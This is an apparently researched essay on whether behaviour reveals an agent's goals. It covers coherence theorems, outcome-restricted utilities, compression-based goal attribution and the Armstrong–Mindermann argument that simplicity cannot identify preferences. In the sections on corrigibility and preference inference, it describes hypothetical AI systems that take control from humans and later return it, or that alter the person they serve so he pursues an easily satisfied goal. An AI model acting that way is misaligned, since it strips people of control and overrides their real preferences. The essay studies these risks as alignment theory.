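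Shah holds that every agent maximizes some utility function, and Thornley that a perfectly sensible agent might not. These claims are compatible because Shah and Thornley describe outcomes differently. Suppose that the collector, in separate fresh choices, takes the album over the egg and the egg minus a dollar over the album. A utility function over the items alone would have to rate the egg minus a dollar at least as high as the egg, but she prefers the egg, so no such function fits her. A function over whole histories can fit her, because it can give the album a higher score when she has just turned down the egg.

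## What changes if utility may depend only on outcomes?

The indicator utility function rewards the oscillator's moves no matter where they lead. An obvious response is to forbid such functions and allow only outcome-based utilities. These depend on states of the world, which are snapshots at one moment, and not on the actions or history that led to them. In the five-cell world, the reward for a step may depend only on the cell where the step ends.

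### Why the oscillator fails

Let V(s) be the value of arriving in cell s, which is the reward for arriving plus the best discounted total the agent can get from there. Stepping right from cell 2 is strictly better than staying only if V(3) > V(2), and stepping left from cell 3 is strictly better than staying only if V(2) > V(3). These conditions can't both hold, and the oscillator makes both moves, so no reward on cells makes it strictly optimal.

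The oscillator can still tie for optimal, but only if cells 2 and 3 have the same reward. If each gives 1 and the other cells give 0, three other policies do just as well: one settles in cell 2, one in cell 3, and one in whichever of the two it reaches first.

The seeker passes the test. With a reward of 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere, the values of arriving in cells 1 to 5 are 6.561, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. They rise from left to right, so stepping right is strictly best in cells 1 to 4, and staying is strictly best in cell 5.

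The same comparison works for all 108 policies. A policy can't be strictly optimal if it moves back and forth between two neighboring cells, or if it stays in whichever of the two it starts in, because each cell would have to be worth more than the other. The 25 policies that avoid both patterns are each strictly optimal for some reward on cells. The restriction therefore excludes the other 83, including the die-roll policy, which alternates between cells 4 and 5.

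### Ties let most policies back in

If a policy only has to tie for best, the restriction excludes far fewer policies. A policy that never ends a step in some particular cell, wherever it starts, is optimal when that cell has a reward of −1 and the rest have 0, because it never incurs the penalty. 100 of the 108 policies avoid some cell in this way. The other eight, such as staying put in every cell, are optimal only if all five cells carry the same reward.

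The twitching robot can also be described as maximizing a non-constant utility function that depends only on outcomes. If its twitches never flood a city, they are optimal for a function that penalizes flooded cities and nothing else. But nobody would conclude that the robot is trying to prevent floods.

Requiring strict optimality would disqualify some good descriptions. If a robot can fetch coffee by two equally short routes, neither route is better for getting coffee. The description "it maximizes the chance that the coffee arrives" would therefore fail the test, even though it may be what the robot's designers intended.

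### A theorem about final states

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), John Wentworth and David Lorell prove a more general result. They assume that the world is deterministic and that the agent always knows the current state. The agent's choice may depend on that state and on the time. Only the state at some final time has value.

The proof works backward from the end. A state's value at an earlier time is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. Suppose the agent could move to either A or B in two situations, and it picks A in one and B in the other. Both choices can be optimal only if A and B are equally valuable at that time. The final states that the policy reaches from A and from B must then be equally valuable too. If this requires final states X and Y to be equally valuable, and also Y and Z, then X and Z must be equally valuable.

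If the chains connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only when every final state has the same value, and then every policy is optimal. If the chains leave some final states unconnected, the policy is also optimal for some set of unequal values. The theorem therefore identifies exactly the policies that are optimal only for a constant utility over final states.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of an agent that could move to any state at any time but always stays where it is. Always staying put also fails in the five-cell world, where the agent can only reach neighboring cells, because the chain runs from cell 1 through cells 2, 3 and 4 to cell 5. The theorem rules out the same eight of the 108 policies as before. It allows the oscillator as long as ending in cell 2 is worth the same as ending in cell 3.

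The theorem extends to agents that are only approximately optimal, since their inconsistent choices then imply that two states are nearly equal in value. It does not extend easily to agents that are unsure what state they are in, because that uncertainty breaks the proof. Wentworth and Lorell regard this as the most important way in which their theorem is a toy.

Like the critic with the *E. coli* example, they answer the vacuity objection by saying that coherence is about utility over something specific, which for them is typically something far off in time. They accept that any policy is optimal again if rewards at earlier steps are unrestricted. They compare this to electric fields. Someone who can put charges anywhere can produce any field, but in a vacuum, away from the charges, only some fields are possible.

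### Forbidding histories but not actions

Reinforcement learning usually imposes a looser restriction. A Markov reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The objection still applies, because the oscillator's indicator function is a Markov reward. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the question of what Markov rewards can express "rather trivial" if a task is just a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state.

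Markov rewards cannot express every task that involves comparing several policies or trajectories (sequences of states and actions). In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove this for each of three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, which must all score equally well and better than the rest; an ordering of policies; and an ordering of trajectories.

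In one of their examples, an agent makes two choices in a row between actions a and b, and the task is to take each action once. Let the rewards be x(a) and x(b) for the first choice and y(a) and y(b) for the second. The totals are:

- **acceptable:** x(a) + γy(b) and x(b) + γy(a)
- **unacceptable:** x(a) + γy(a) and x(b) + γy(b)

The two acceptable totals have the same sum as the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable totals can't both be higher than both unacceptable ones. The task "always move in the same direction" on a grid is also impossible to express. A reward that could depend on earlier moves could express both tasks.

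These failures are common in small environments. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting they tried, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, rewards could not express all of the sets, and they could express fewer when the acceptable policies were less alike. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even if no single reward expresses it in all of them.

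Every policy maximizes some reward, even though many tasks can't be expressed by any reward. These results are compatible because the vacuity objection only needs a reward that ranks one given policy highest, however it ranks the others. A designer may need a reward that ranks all the policies correctly, because training in a complex environment often fails to find the best one, as Skalse and Abate point out. So a claim about utility would be more informative if we knew how a system ranks the options it rejects, but an observer normally sees only the option it takes.

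### What the restriction leaves out

Many things people care about depend on more than the state of the world at one moment. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any single year doesn't settle whether she has succeeded, since the records of earlier readers may be lost or forged. He also describes a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest.

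Promises and fairness also depend on what happened before the outcome. Whether a payment of $50 keeps a promise depends on what someone said beforehand. In Machina's example of the mother with one treat, the outcome may look the same whether she tossed a coin or chose which child got it.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, draws the distinction differently. An agent has preferences about future states if it chooses between courses of action by how the world will be after it has finished, and especially long after. Other preferences may depend on what happens along the way. He first called these "preferences over trajectories," but changed the term because it confused readers. A restaurant customer has such a preference if she keeps paying a cent to swap one pizza for another because she enjoys making the waiter run back and forth.

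In the comments, Byrnes says that an agent's preferences can be purely about future states even if they cover several dates, such as the years 3000 and 4000. By that standard, the thousand-year book probably qualifies, since most of those years come after the author has finished her work, although you can't tell from any single snapshot whether she succeeded. The song doesn't qualify, because playing it is the course of action. Byrnes's distinction is less restrictive than a rule that allows only preferences about a single snapshot, and seems closer to what people usually mean by pursuing an outcome.

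Byrnes wanted the distinction for AI safety work on how to build a system that lets people switch it off or change its goals. He argues that "the humans will remain in control" can't be turned into a ranking of distant future states. A system that chose plans only by whether humans end up in control could take control away from them now and give it back much later. He suggests scoring each plan both on its eventual results and on whether humans stay in control throughout.

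A critic replied that this was far too abstract and asked for the mathematics. Byrnes said that nobody knows how to formalize such concepts, and that he was only rebutting an argument that the approach could never work. Another commenter thought that even whole histories omit some information. Whether a machine can be switched off depends on what would happen if someone tried, and a history in which nobody tries doesn't include that. Skalse and Abate similarly conclude that Markov rewards typically can't express the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state," which depends on what the agent could have done.

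### States that record the past

The restriction also has a loophole, because a state can record which action led to it. Suppose the five-cell agent leaves a mark showing where it was one step ago, and the mark counts as part of the state. "In cell 3, having come from 2" and "in cell 3, having stayed there" are now different states. A reward of 1 for every state that the oscillator's moves produce, and 0 for the rest, makes the oscillator strictly optimal again. This works for all 108 policies, because different moves from the same cell always end in different cells, so the previous and current cells together determine the action.

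Real states contain far more than one mark. Ngo considers a traveler who pays for each leg of a round trip from San Francisco. She returns slightly older, perhaps sunburned, and with memories of the trip. Her final state therefore differs from her starting state, so even a utility function over complete snapshots of the world can fit her choices.

The loophole may be even wider in principle. If the laws of physics are reversible, a complete description of the universe at one moment determines everything that came before, so a ranking of final states can reproduce any ranking of histories. Ngo sets this possibility aside because predictions about advanced AI shouldn't depend on such fine physical detail. That is reasonable, but it means utility may depend only on coarse states, which leave out memories, marks and the positions of individual particles. Someone has to choose what to leave out,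 just as someone had to decide whether Maurice's two ways of staying at home were different outcomes.

### When is the restriction justified?

If a coarse list of outcomes is fixed in advance, the restriction answers part of the objection. When reward depends only on the current cell, an agent that steps from cell 2 to cell 3 and back either values the two cells equally or isn't maximizing any reward on cells. An observer couldn't conclude that much if every utility function were allowed. But most of the 108 policies still maximize some non-constant reward, and no one would call many of the remaining utility functions, such as the penalty for floods, the system's goal.

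Consistency gives us no reason to restrict utility to outcomes. Ngo notes that no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility to be about states instead of histories. A commenter on the toy theorem made the same complaint, agreeing that a utility maximizer from the restricted set may well be frightening but asking why we should expect a superintelligence to come from that set.

A researcher can hypothesize that a particular system's utility depends only on outcomes, provided she names the outcomes before looking at the behavior and accepts that the hypothesis may fail. To expect in advance that it will hold, she needs evidence about how the system was produced, such as a training process that scored it only on results. Even then, a system trained only on whether parcels arrive might learn a preference for something else that accompanied successful deliveries, such as following a familiar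 route.

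## Can a short description separate real goals from invented ones?

A goal worth naming would have a short description and still determine most of what the system does. A utility function that penalizes flooded cities is short, but it fits almost every other system as well as the twitching robot. The robot's indicator function does fit only the robot, but describing it takes as long as describing the robot's whole policy.

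The compression account offers a test for goal attributions, which are claims that a particular system pursues a particular goal. A planner is a procedure that turns a utility function into a policy, whether well or badly. A goal attribution is informative if the utility function plus the planner takes less space to write down than the best description of the behavior that mentions no goal. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, an agent's "telos," which is the complexity of its behavior minus the complexity of the simplest utility function that fits that behavior.

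### Counting the bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed language. Picking one of N possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so picking one of eight takes three. A table that specifies one of the 108 five-cell policies takes log₂ 108 ≈ 6.8 bits. Naming a target cell takes only log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, which saves about 4.4. But the reader also needs the planner, which works out the step from each cell toward the target, and any realistic planner takes more than 4.4 bits to specify.

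In a row of a hundred cells, there are 4 × 3⁹⁸ policies, so a table specifying one of them takes about 157 bits. Naming a target takes 6.6 bits. If the planner takes 100 bits, the full goal description takes about 107 bits, 50 fewer than the table. The planner stays the same length however long the row is, while the table grows by about 1.6 bits per cell, so with a planner of this size the goal description is shorter than the table in any row of 68 cells or more.

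The indicator utility function never gives a shorter description than the table. It takes 157 bits, the same as the table, and the planner adds another 100, for a total of 257 bits.

A saving of 151 bits, before counting the bits needed to describe the planner, is also unlikely to be a coincidence. Only a hundred of the roughly 2¹⁵⁷ policies go straight to some target cell and stay there, so a policy drawn at random has about a 1 in 2¹⁵¹ chance of being one of them.

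The goal description can be shorter than the table even if the agent makes some mistakes. Suppose the agent makes the wrong move in five of the hundred cells. It takes about 7 bits to give the number of mistakes, 26 to say where they are, and 5 to say which of the two wrong moves the agent makes each time. The goal description then takes about 145 bits, which is still fewer than the table takes. With ten mistakes it takes about 167 bits, which is more than the table takes.

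These counts depend on the programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed language. Switching to another language changes K by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. This constant hardly matters for a very complex object, but it can decide the result for a row of a hundred cells, since some languages might have a short built-in command for planning. No program can compute K for every object, so researchers compare descriptions from a limited set.

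### Dennett's dots

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used the same idea to ask in what sense beliefs and desires exist. People predict one another's behavior well by attributing beliefs and desires, so that behavior must contain some pattern that makes the predictions work. Dennett wanted to know when such a pattern is real.

Dennett starts with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A computer program prints five black bars on a white background and adds random noise. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise changes nine dots, the sender can instead describe the bars and list the exceptions, and the list takes about 70 bits. With 225 changed dots, the list takes about 725 bits. With 450, it takes about 895, and describing the bars and giving the number of exceptions uses up the remaining 5 or so. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description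 of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot record, even if nobody has found that description.

The sender could cheat by calling one picture "F" and transmitting a single letter. Dennett answers in a footnote that the receiver needs a system that can name every possible picture. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ of them, so the longest names take as many bits as the record. The same reply works against the indicator function. "It maximizes the twitching function" is a short description only if the listener already knows which function that is, and explaining it takes as many bits as describing the policy.

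Dennett then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about their neighbors. A large enough arrangement of cells can work as a computer, so it can play chess. Predicting its next move by applying the rule requires updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of generations, but an observer who recognizes a chess player can just look for a good move. Dennett calls the second approach the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. It is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may wreck the machine. It saves a lot of calculation, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

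The same behavior can contain more than one real pattern. Dennett imagines two people who attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to the same woman. Both predict her well over the long run, but they disagree about some important cases, and each dismisses their own failed predictions as noise. He thinks there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right.

How briefly we can describe the twitching robot also depends on whether we are describing its twitches or its policy. If the robot chooses each twitch with a fresh random number, no description will shorten the record of its twitches. But The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a book of Dennett's essays, points out that randomness is very easy to compress if we only have to reproduce the statistics, since we can model coin tossing by tossing a coin. The robot's policy takes one line, "choose every action with equal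 probability." Attributing a goal to the robot wouldn't shorten either the record or the policy.

### Reflexes that are just as short

The comparison so far has been between the goal and a table, but the compression account requires comparing the goal with the *best* description that mentions no goal. For the seeker, that is something like "step right if you can, otherwise stay." This reflex takes 1.6 bits to pick one of three directions, plus a very short rule. "Reach the right end" takes 6.6 bits plus a planner, but it can be about as short as the reflex if the language has a short phrase for the end of the row and for going there. The two descriptions give the same policy, so counting bits in this one row cannot show whether the seeker has a reflex or a goal.

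The rule "step right when below 37, left when above it, and stay at 37" also describes an agent that heads for cell 37. It contains the same number as the goal and needs no planner. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, make this point about a thermostat, one of Dennett's examples. The rule "if it is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

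A goal is more likely to be the shorter description when no simple rule gives the right moves. Suppose the hundred cells form a maze, and both descriptions can refer to its map. A table of moves still takes about 150 bits, because the shortest route to the exit may turn at any cell. The goal still takes 6.6 bits, plus the length of a planner.

One could shorten the table by replacing it with a program that searches the map for the shortest route to the exit. But that program is a planner with a target, even if the word "goal" appears nowhere in it. Whether the goal description is shorter than any goal-free description then depends on whether we count this program as goal-free.

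### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues formalize the comparison between the two kinds of description. An observer watches a system receive inputs and produce outputs, and can describe it either as a *device*, using a rule that maps past inputs and outputs directly to the next output, or as an *agent*, using a utility function. To predict an agent's actions, the observer works out which ones are best in its environment according to that utility function.

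Each explanation covers many candidates, and the observer gives every candidate a prior weight. The observer then calculates how probable each candidate makes the observed behavior and takes the weighted average. Write D for the average over devices and A for the average over agents. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D).

This is equivalent to comparing description lengths, because an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for an event with probability p. If the behavior has a probability of 1/1,024 for a device and 1/32 for an agent, the device description takes 10 bits and the agent description takes 5. The odds are then 32 to 1 that the system is an agent.

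In the most general version, a device whose program is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The maze problem then returns, because one of the devices is a program that contains a planner and can imitate any agent. Devices can therefore explain any agent's behavior with a fixed number of extra bits, however long the behavior goes on.

Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length, because a device that imitates an agent has to do the planning itself. But the observer does the planning for agents, and that time isn't penalized, so nearly everything may now look like an agent. As one possible remedy, they propose doubling the length penalty for utility functions, giving each a weight of 2^(−2ℓ), where ℓ is its length. They don't argue that double is the right amount, but it does help against indicator functions. An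 indicator function is about as long as the device it copies, so the doubled penalty gives the device more weight.

The experiments used much smaller sets of candidates. A triangle, which may be a device or an agent, moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, deterministic rules. An agent knows the whole map and wants to reach one of the four balloons. Either may make errors, and the observer averages over possible error rates.

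For devices, this averaging shortens the description of regular reactions. In a new situation, each of the four actions has a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has reacted to that situation once before, the same reaction has a probability of 2/5 the next time. After two identical reactions the probability is 1/2, and it keeps rising with each repetition.

Orseau and colleagues report their results in natural logarithms. Converted to bits, they are:

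| Path of the triangle | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Taking 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 121 | 104 |
| Heading for one balloon, then for another | 93 | 44 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

The triangle that goes straight to a balloon has a difference of 10 bits, which makes the odds nearly a thousand to one. The triangle on the long route takes almost twice as many steps as necessary, but it also counts as an agent because a simple reaction rule explains its route even less well than a goal does.

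The result for the triangle that changes balloons depends on an extra assumption that agents may switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. If they had to keep one goal throughout, the agent description would take 133 bits and the device description would be shorter.

Under Dennett's test, a description captures a pattern only if it is shorter than a plain record of the moves. There are four possible moves, so a record takes 2 bits per step, or 50 bits for the circling triangle. The device description is about half as long as that record, and the agent description is slightly longer than it. For the random path, the record takes 200 bits and is shorter than both descriptions, so neither captures a pattern. The formula still gives a 92% probability that the random triangle is a device, because it allows only two possibilities, device or agent.

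The experimenter could make the triangle follow any path, so it had no goal or reflex of its own to discover. The experiments test whether the method gives sensible results for familiar kinds of movement, and it does. But the results depend heavily on the list of goals. For example, someone might say that the triangle following the walls wants to avoid them, but that isn't one of the four goals on the list.

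Adding more goals can also make agents harder to distinguish from devices. Suppose the list included an indicator function for each of the 280 trillion devices, and these functions shared half of the total weight for agents. Agents would then explain any path almost as well as devices do, with a description only about one bit longer. The circling triangle would no longer be clearly a device. These experiments exclude invented goals because Orseau and colleagues chose four sensible ones.

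*Agents and Devices* gives the probability that a system is an agent, whereas *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adapts entropy-based inverse reinforcement learning to measure how goal-directed a system is.

### How rarely does a random policy do as well?

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, accepts that any policy is optimal for its own indicator function. But in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she rejects the conclusion that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann drew from this kind of reasoning, that behavior alone cannot reveal a system's goals. She proposes looking at how hard it is to do as well as the system does.

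Kosoy and Alexander Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, define an agent's intelligence relative to a given objective as

g = −log Pr[a random policy does at least as well as the agent].

If only one random policy in 1,024 can match an agent, that agent has g = 10, using base-2 logarithms. The value of g depends on how one draws the random policies and on what one assumes about the world. Kosoy and Appel suggest distributions that favor simple possibilities for both.

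This gives a score for an agent whose objective we already know. To infer the objective, Kosoy weighs the rarity of the agent's success against the complexity of the utility function. *PreDCA*, another writer's explanation of her alignment proposal of the same name, gives the formula:

Pr(U) ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy does at least as well on U].

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." A utility function's score is the rarity of the agent's success minus the function's length, both measured in bits. Each extra bit of length lowers the score unless it makes the agent's success at least twice as rare.

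The five-cell seeker shows how this works. Suppose it may start anywhere and all 108 policies are equally likely. If we ignore the couple of bits needed to say what kind of function each one is, the scores are:

| Utility function | Rarity of success | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same reward everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A penalty for being in cell 1 | 1.6 | 2.3 | −0.7 |
| A reward for time in cell 5 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
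| The seeker's indicator function | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0 |

The penalty for cell 1 corresponds to the penalty for floods. A third of all policies avoid cell 1 as well as the seeker does, so the seeker's success gains only 1.6 bits, fewer than it takes to name the cell. The indicator function makes the seeker's success as rare as possible, but its description is long enough to cancel the whole gain. Only the reward for time in cell 5 gains more bits than its description takes.

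### When the agent makes mistakes

The seeker is perfect at reaching cell 5, but the choice of random policies matters much more for an agent that makes mistakes. A commenter on *PreDCA* asked what happens if all sequences of actions are equally likely. If a person then takes more actions than there are bits in a full description of their brain, the formula seems to imply that they want to act exactly as their brain makes them act.

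For some agents, the more choices we observe, the more the formula favors an invented goal over the real one. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 choices between two options, and its goal, which takes 100 bits to describe, is to choose correctly each time. It is right 90% of the time, and a 1,000-bit program produces all its choices, including the mistakes. A random sequence of choices does at least as well with a probability of about 2^(−5,300), so subtracting the 100 bits gives the real goal a score of about 5,200. The invented goal is the indicator function for the agent's exact sequence, which takes only the program's 1,000 bits to describe. A random sequence matches it with a probability of 2^(−10,000), so the invented goal scores 9,000. After only 1,000 choices, the real goal would have scored about 435 and the invented one 0.

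According to one reply in the same discussion, when there are more than two actions to choose from, the invented function gains with each additional action it specifies, even if no short program generates those actions. That calculation uses only one bit per action, but picking one of N actions takes log₂ N bits, which exactly cancels the gain in rarity.

The proposed repair is to draw simple policies more often, giving a policy with an n-bit program a probability of roughly 2^(−n). The agent's exact behavior then has a probability of about 2^(−1,000), however many choices it makes, and the indicator function scores about 0. Suppose the shortest program that does as well as the agent combines the 100-bit goal with a 200-bit planner that turns it into perfect choices. That program is about 300 bits long, so the real goal scores about 200, higher than the indicator function.

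But the seeker's goal now leads by only the length of the planner. In general, if a planner can turn a utility function into behavior at least as good as the agent's, then the function and the planner together form a program that does as well, so the rarity can't exceed their combined length by more than a small constant. The seeker's goal gained 1.6 bits with every cell added to the row when all policies were equally likely, but it stops gaining once the row is long enough if simple policies are favored. In a language with a short built-in command for planning, it might gain almost nothing. *Agents and Devices* addresses the same problem, which arises there with devices that contain a planner, by penalizing computing time.

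A good score also doesn't fully determine the utility function. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asked whether one could change a utility function far from anything the agent does without making its policy less optimal. Kosoy agreed that this refuted one of her conjectures as stated. One can set the utility to zero after some action the agent never takes, and the same policy remains optimal.

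Another commenter on *PreDCA* worried about goals that usually go together. Suppose one utility function measures human happiness by certain chemical states in the brain, while another measures what people would value if they were much wiser. An ordinary person's behavior probably improves on random behavior by about as much under either function. The chemical definition is probably shorter, so the formula would favor it, even though it gives a high value to a future in which all human brains sit in vats that keep them feeling happy.

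## Why does simplicity alone not identify the goal?

Someone who drinks four cups of coffee a day may want them, or may want to quit but fail every morning. Each explanation combines a goal with a planner, which works in the first case and fails in the second. The bit counts for the seeker didn't involve this choice because they were based on a planner that always finds the best route. An observer who knows neither the goal nor the planner has to infer both from the same behavior.

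Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't identify an agent's goal from behavior alone, even if she always favors simple explanations. They assume she knows how the environment works and knows the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, so she has nothing more to learn by watching it. They model the agent as a reward function, which represents its goal, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the agent if together they produce its policy.

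### Any goal fits, given the right planner

For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner returns that policy whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose the observer knows that the seeker's goal is to be in one of the five cells. A planner assigns one of the 108 policies to each possible goal, so there are 108⁵ possible planners, about 14.7 billion. About 136 million of these assign the seeker's policy to the goal of being in cell 5, and the same number assign it to the goal of being in cell 1. If the observer thinks all planners are equally likely, seeing the seeker walk to cell 5 and stay there gives her no evidence that its goal is to be there.

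Acting on the wrong reward function can lead to poor results. A policy's regret is how much less total reward it gets than the best policy would. Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that for any policy, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, total reward in the five-cell world ranges from −10 to 10, so the largest possible regret is 20. Someone who knows nothing about the reward function therefore risks a regret of at least 10, whichever policy she chooses.

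A reviewer of the conference version, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), thought that this part added little to Everitt's proof. It is also unsurprising that nothing follows about the goal if the planner could be anything. Results of this kind usually disappear once simpler hypotheses get more weight, and the paper's new claim was that this one does not.

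### Three pairs that are nearly as short as possible

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy. For the seeker, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What the seeker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest immediate reward | The seeker's indicator function | To move to cell 5 and stay there |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | The indicator function times −1 | To avoid doing that |
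| Ignores the reward function | 0 everywhere | Nothing |

All three predict the same move in every cell, but they have very different implications for anyone who wants to help the seeker. If it wants to reach cell 5, a helper should clear the way. If it wants to avoid cell 5, it is making the worst available move at every step, and a helper should block its path. If it wants nothing, a helper has no reason to do either.

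Description length doesn't rule these pairs out, because they can be almost as short as the goal and its planner. In the row of a hundred cells, the goal and its planner take about 107 bits. An indicator function that lists every move takes 157 bits, but a shorter one can contain the 107-bit program, run it to find the seeker's move, and give a reward of 1 for that move. If the comparison and the greedy planner take another 10 bits, the whole description takes about 117. The planner that ignores its reward function can contain the same program, and its description is then of similar length.

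The theorem generalizes this. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function produces the agent's policy, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Each of the three degenerate pairs adds only a little code to that program, so each is at most a constant c longer than the shortest compatible pair, however complicated the agent is.

Even a small constant can matter, though, because a 10-bit difference means odds of about a thousand to one. The same conference reviewer warned that the constant could be large and asked for an upper bound. The theorem therefore shows that the degenerate pairs are always almost as simple as the simplest pair, but not that an observer who follows Occam's razor will choose one.

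In a separate result, Armstrong and Mindermann show that the sign of the rewards can be reversed without changing the behavior. For any compatible pair, multiplying the rewards by −1 cancels out if the planner is also replaced with one that does the opposite of what the original would do for any given rewards. The seeker could be maximizing its time in cell 5, or it could hate cell 5 and always choose the worst actions for avoiding it. The second description is longer by perhaps a couple of bits.

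### Why more environments don't help

If the planner is known, an observer can learn a lot about the reward by changing the environment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the agent maximizes reward plus entropy, its behavior in a single environment determines the reward except for added terms of the form v(s) − γv(s′), which cancel over successive steps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards up to a constant, if the effects of actions differ enough between them.

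Observing the agent in several environments doesn't identify its goal when the planner is unrestricted. We can treat the environments as one large environment whose state includes which of them the agent is in. The agent then has a single policy, and the theorem still applies to it. The sign reversal needs no adjustment, because a planner that minimizes −R acts the same way in every environment as one that maximizes R.

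*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* gives an example in which the agent's whole program is known. The agent presses button B(0) until an observer presses button X, then presses B(1) until the observer presses X again, and so on. Perhaps the agent values pressing B(0), and X makes it malfunction. Perhaps it values pressing B(1) and malfunctions until the observer presses X. Or perhaps it values pressing whichever button X has selected. The observer cannot learn which of these is true by pressing X, no matter how often she does it.

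### Would the same argument defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, replied that if the argument shows that simplicity can't identify a person's goals, it should also show that simplicity can't identify the laws of nature, which few philosophers of science would accept. Physicists explain events by applying laws to initial conditions. They could instead say that the universe began as an empty void and that its only law is "then all these events happen." Or they could count the entire sequence of events as the initial conditions and have laws that do nothing. Both descriptions are only slightly longer than the shortest description of the events.

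One reason is that two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behavior and still lead to very different results if a machine acts on them. Physicists, by contrast, can tolerate ambiguity between theories that make the same predictions. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* describes a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity prescribes. An engineer could use this theory just as well as Einstein's.

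Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a machine that can alter the person it serves so that he pursues a new goal. Either his preferences now include that goal, or they are unchanged and the machine has forced him to act against them. Both accounts fit everything he does before and after the change. If the machine assigns even a small probability to the first account, altering him may look worthwhile, as long as the new goal is very easy to satisfy and pursuing it does little harm by his old standards.

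Kokotajlo pointed out that physicists also ask what would have happened if things had been different, for instance if someone had posted nuclear launch codes on the internet. If the law is just a list of everything that happens, changing the initial conditions doesn't change the events, and posting the codes looks harmless. So physicists need the right division between laws and initial conditions too.

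I find another answer from the same discussion more convincing. The laws of physics apply at every moment to a different state of the world, so the record of events contains an enormous number of tests of the same laws. A planner, by contrast, takes a whole reward function and returns a whole policy, and the observer sees only one such policy and never the reward function that produced it.

### Is the intended pair the shortest?

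Kokotajlo's other objection is that the shortness of the degenerate pairs does not establish that the intended pair, the one people would judge reasonable, is longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is complicated because it has to specify every bias and its strength. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair has to get such details right. It also depends on judgments that vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order in which questions are asked.

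Kokotajlo accepts that the intended pair is complicated, but a person's policy is complicated too. If people's behavior comes from goals and a biased planner, the intended pair could be the shortest way to produce it. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each would contain the intended pair plus a wrapper.

Armstrong replies in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that biases and preferences together contain more information than behavior does. Under a degenerate pair, the agent's mistakes are trivial to describe because it makes either none or the worst possible one every time, but under the intended pair, the size of the mistake differs in almost every situation. A program that gives both the policy and all these mistakes should be longer than one that gives only the policy, unless there is a short way to calculate the mistakes from the policy, and nobody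 has found one.

Kokotajlo thought this assumed what it was supposed to prove. If the shortest program for the policy already works by running goals through a biased planner, the information about mistakes adds no complexity. He seems right that the argument leaves this possibility open, and Armstrong and Mindermann call their claim a conjecture. The intended pair may well be the shortest for a simple agent such as the seeker. This is doubtful for people, as Kokotajlo acknowledged. He expected the best theory of the brain to have many parts that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function, so people would still have to debate which parts count as goals.

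### The choice of language

The shortest pair also depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the intended pair is the single symbol "0" and every other pair is extremely long. Their theorem is false in that language for any small value of c. They therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which the wrappers are short, but defining "reasonable" is a long-standing open problem.

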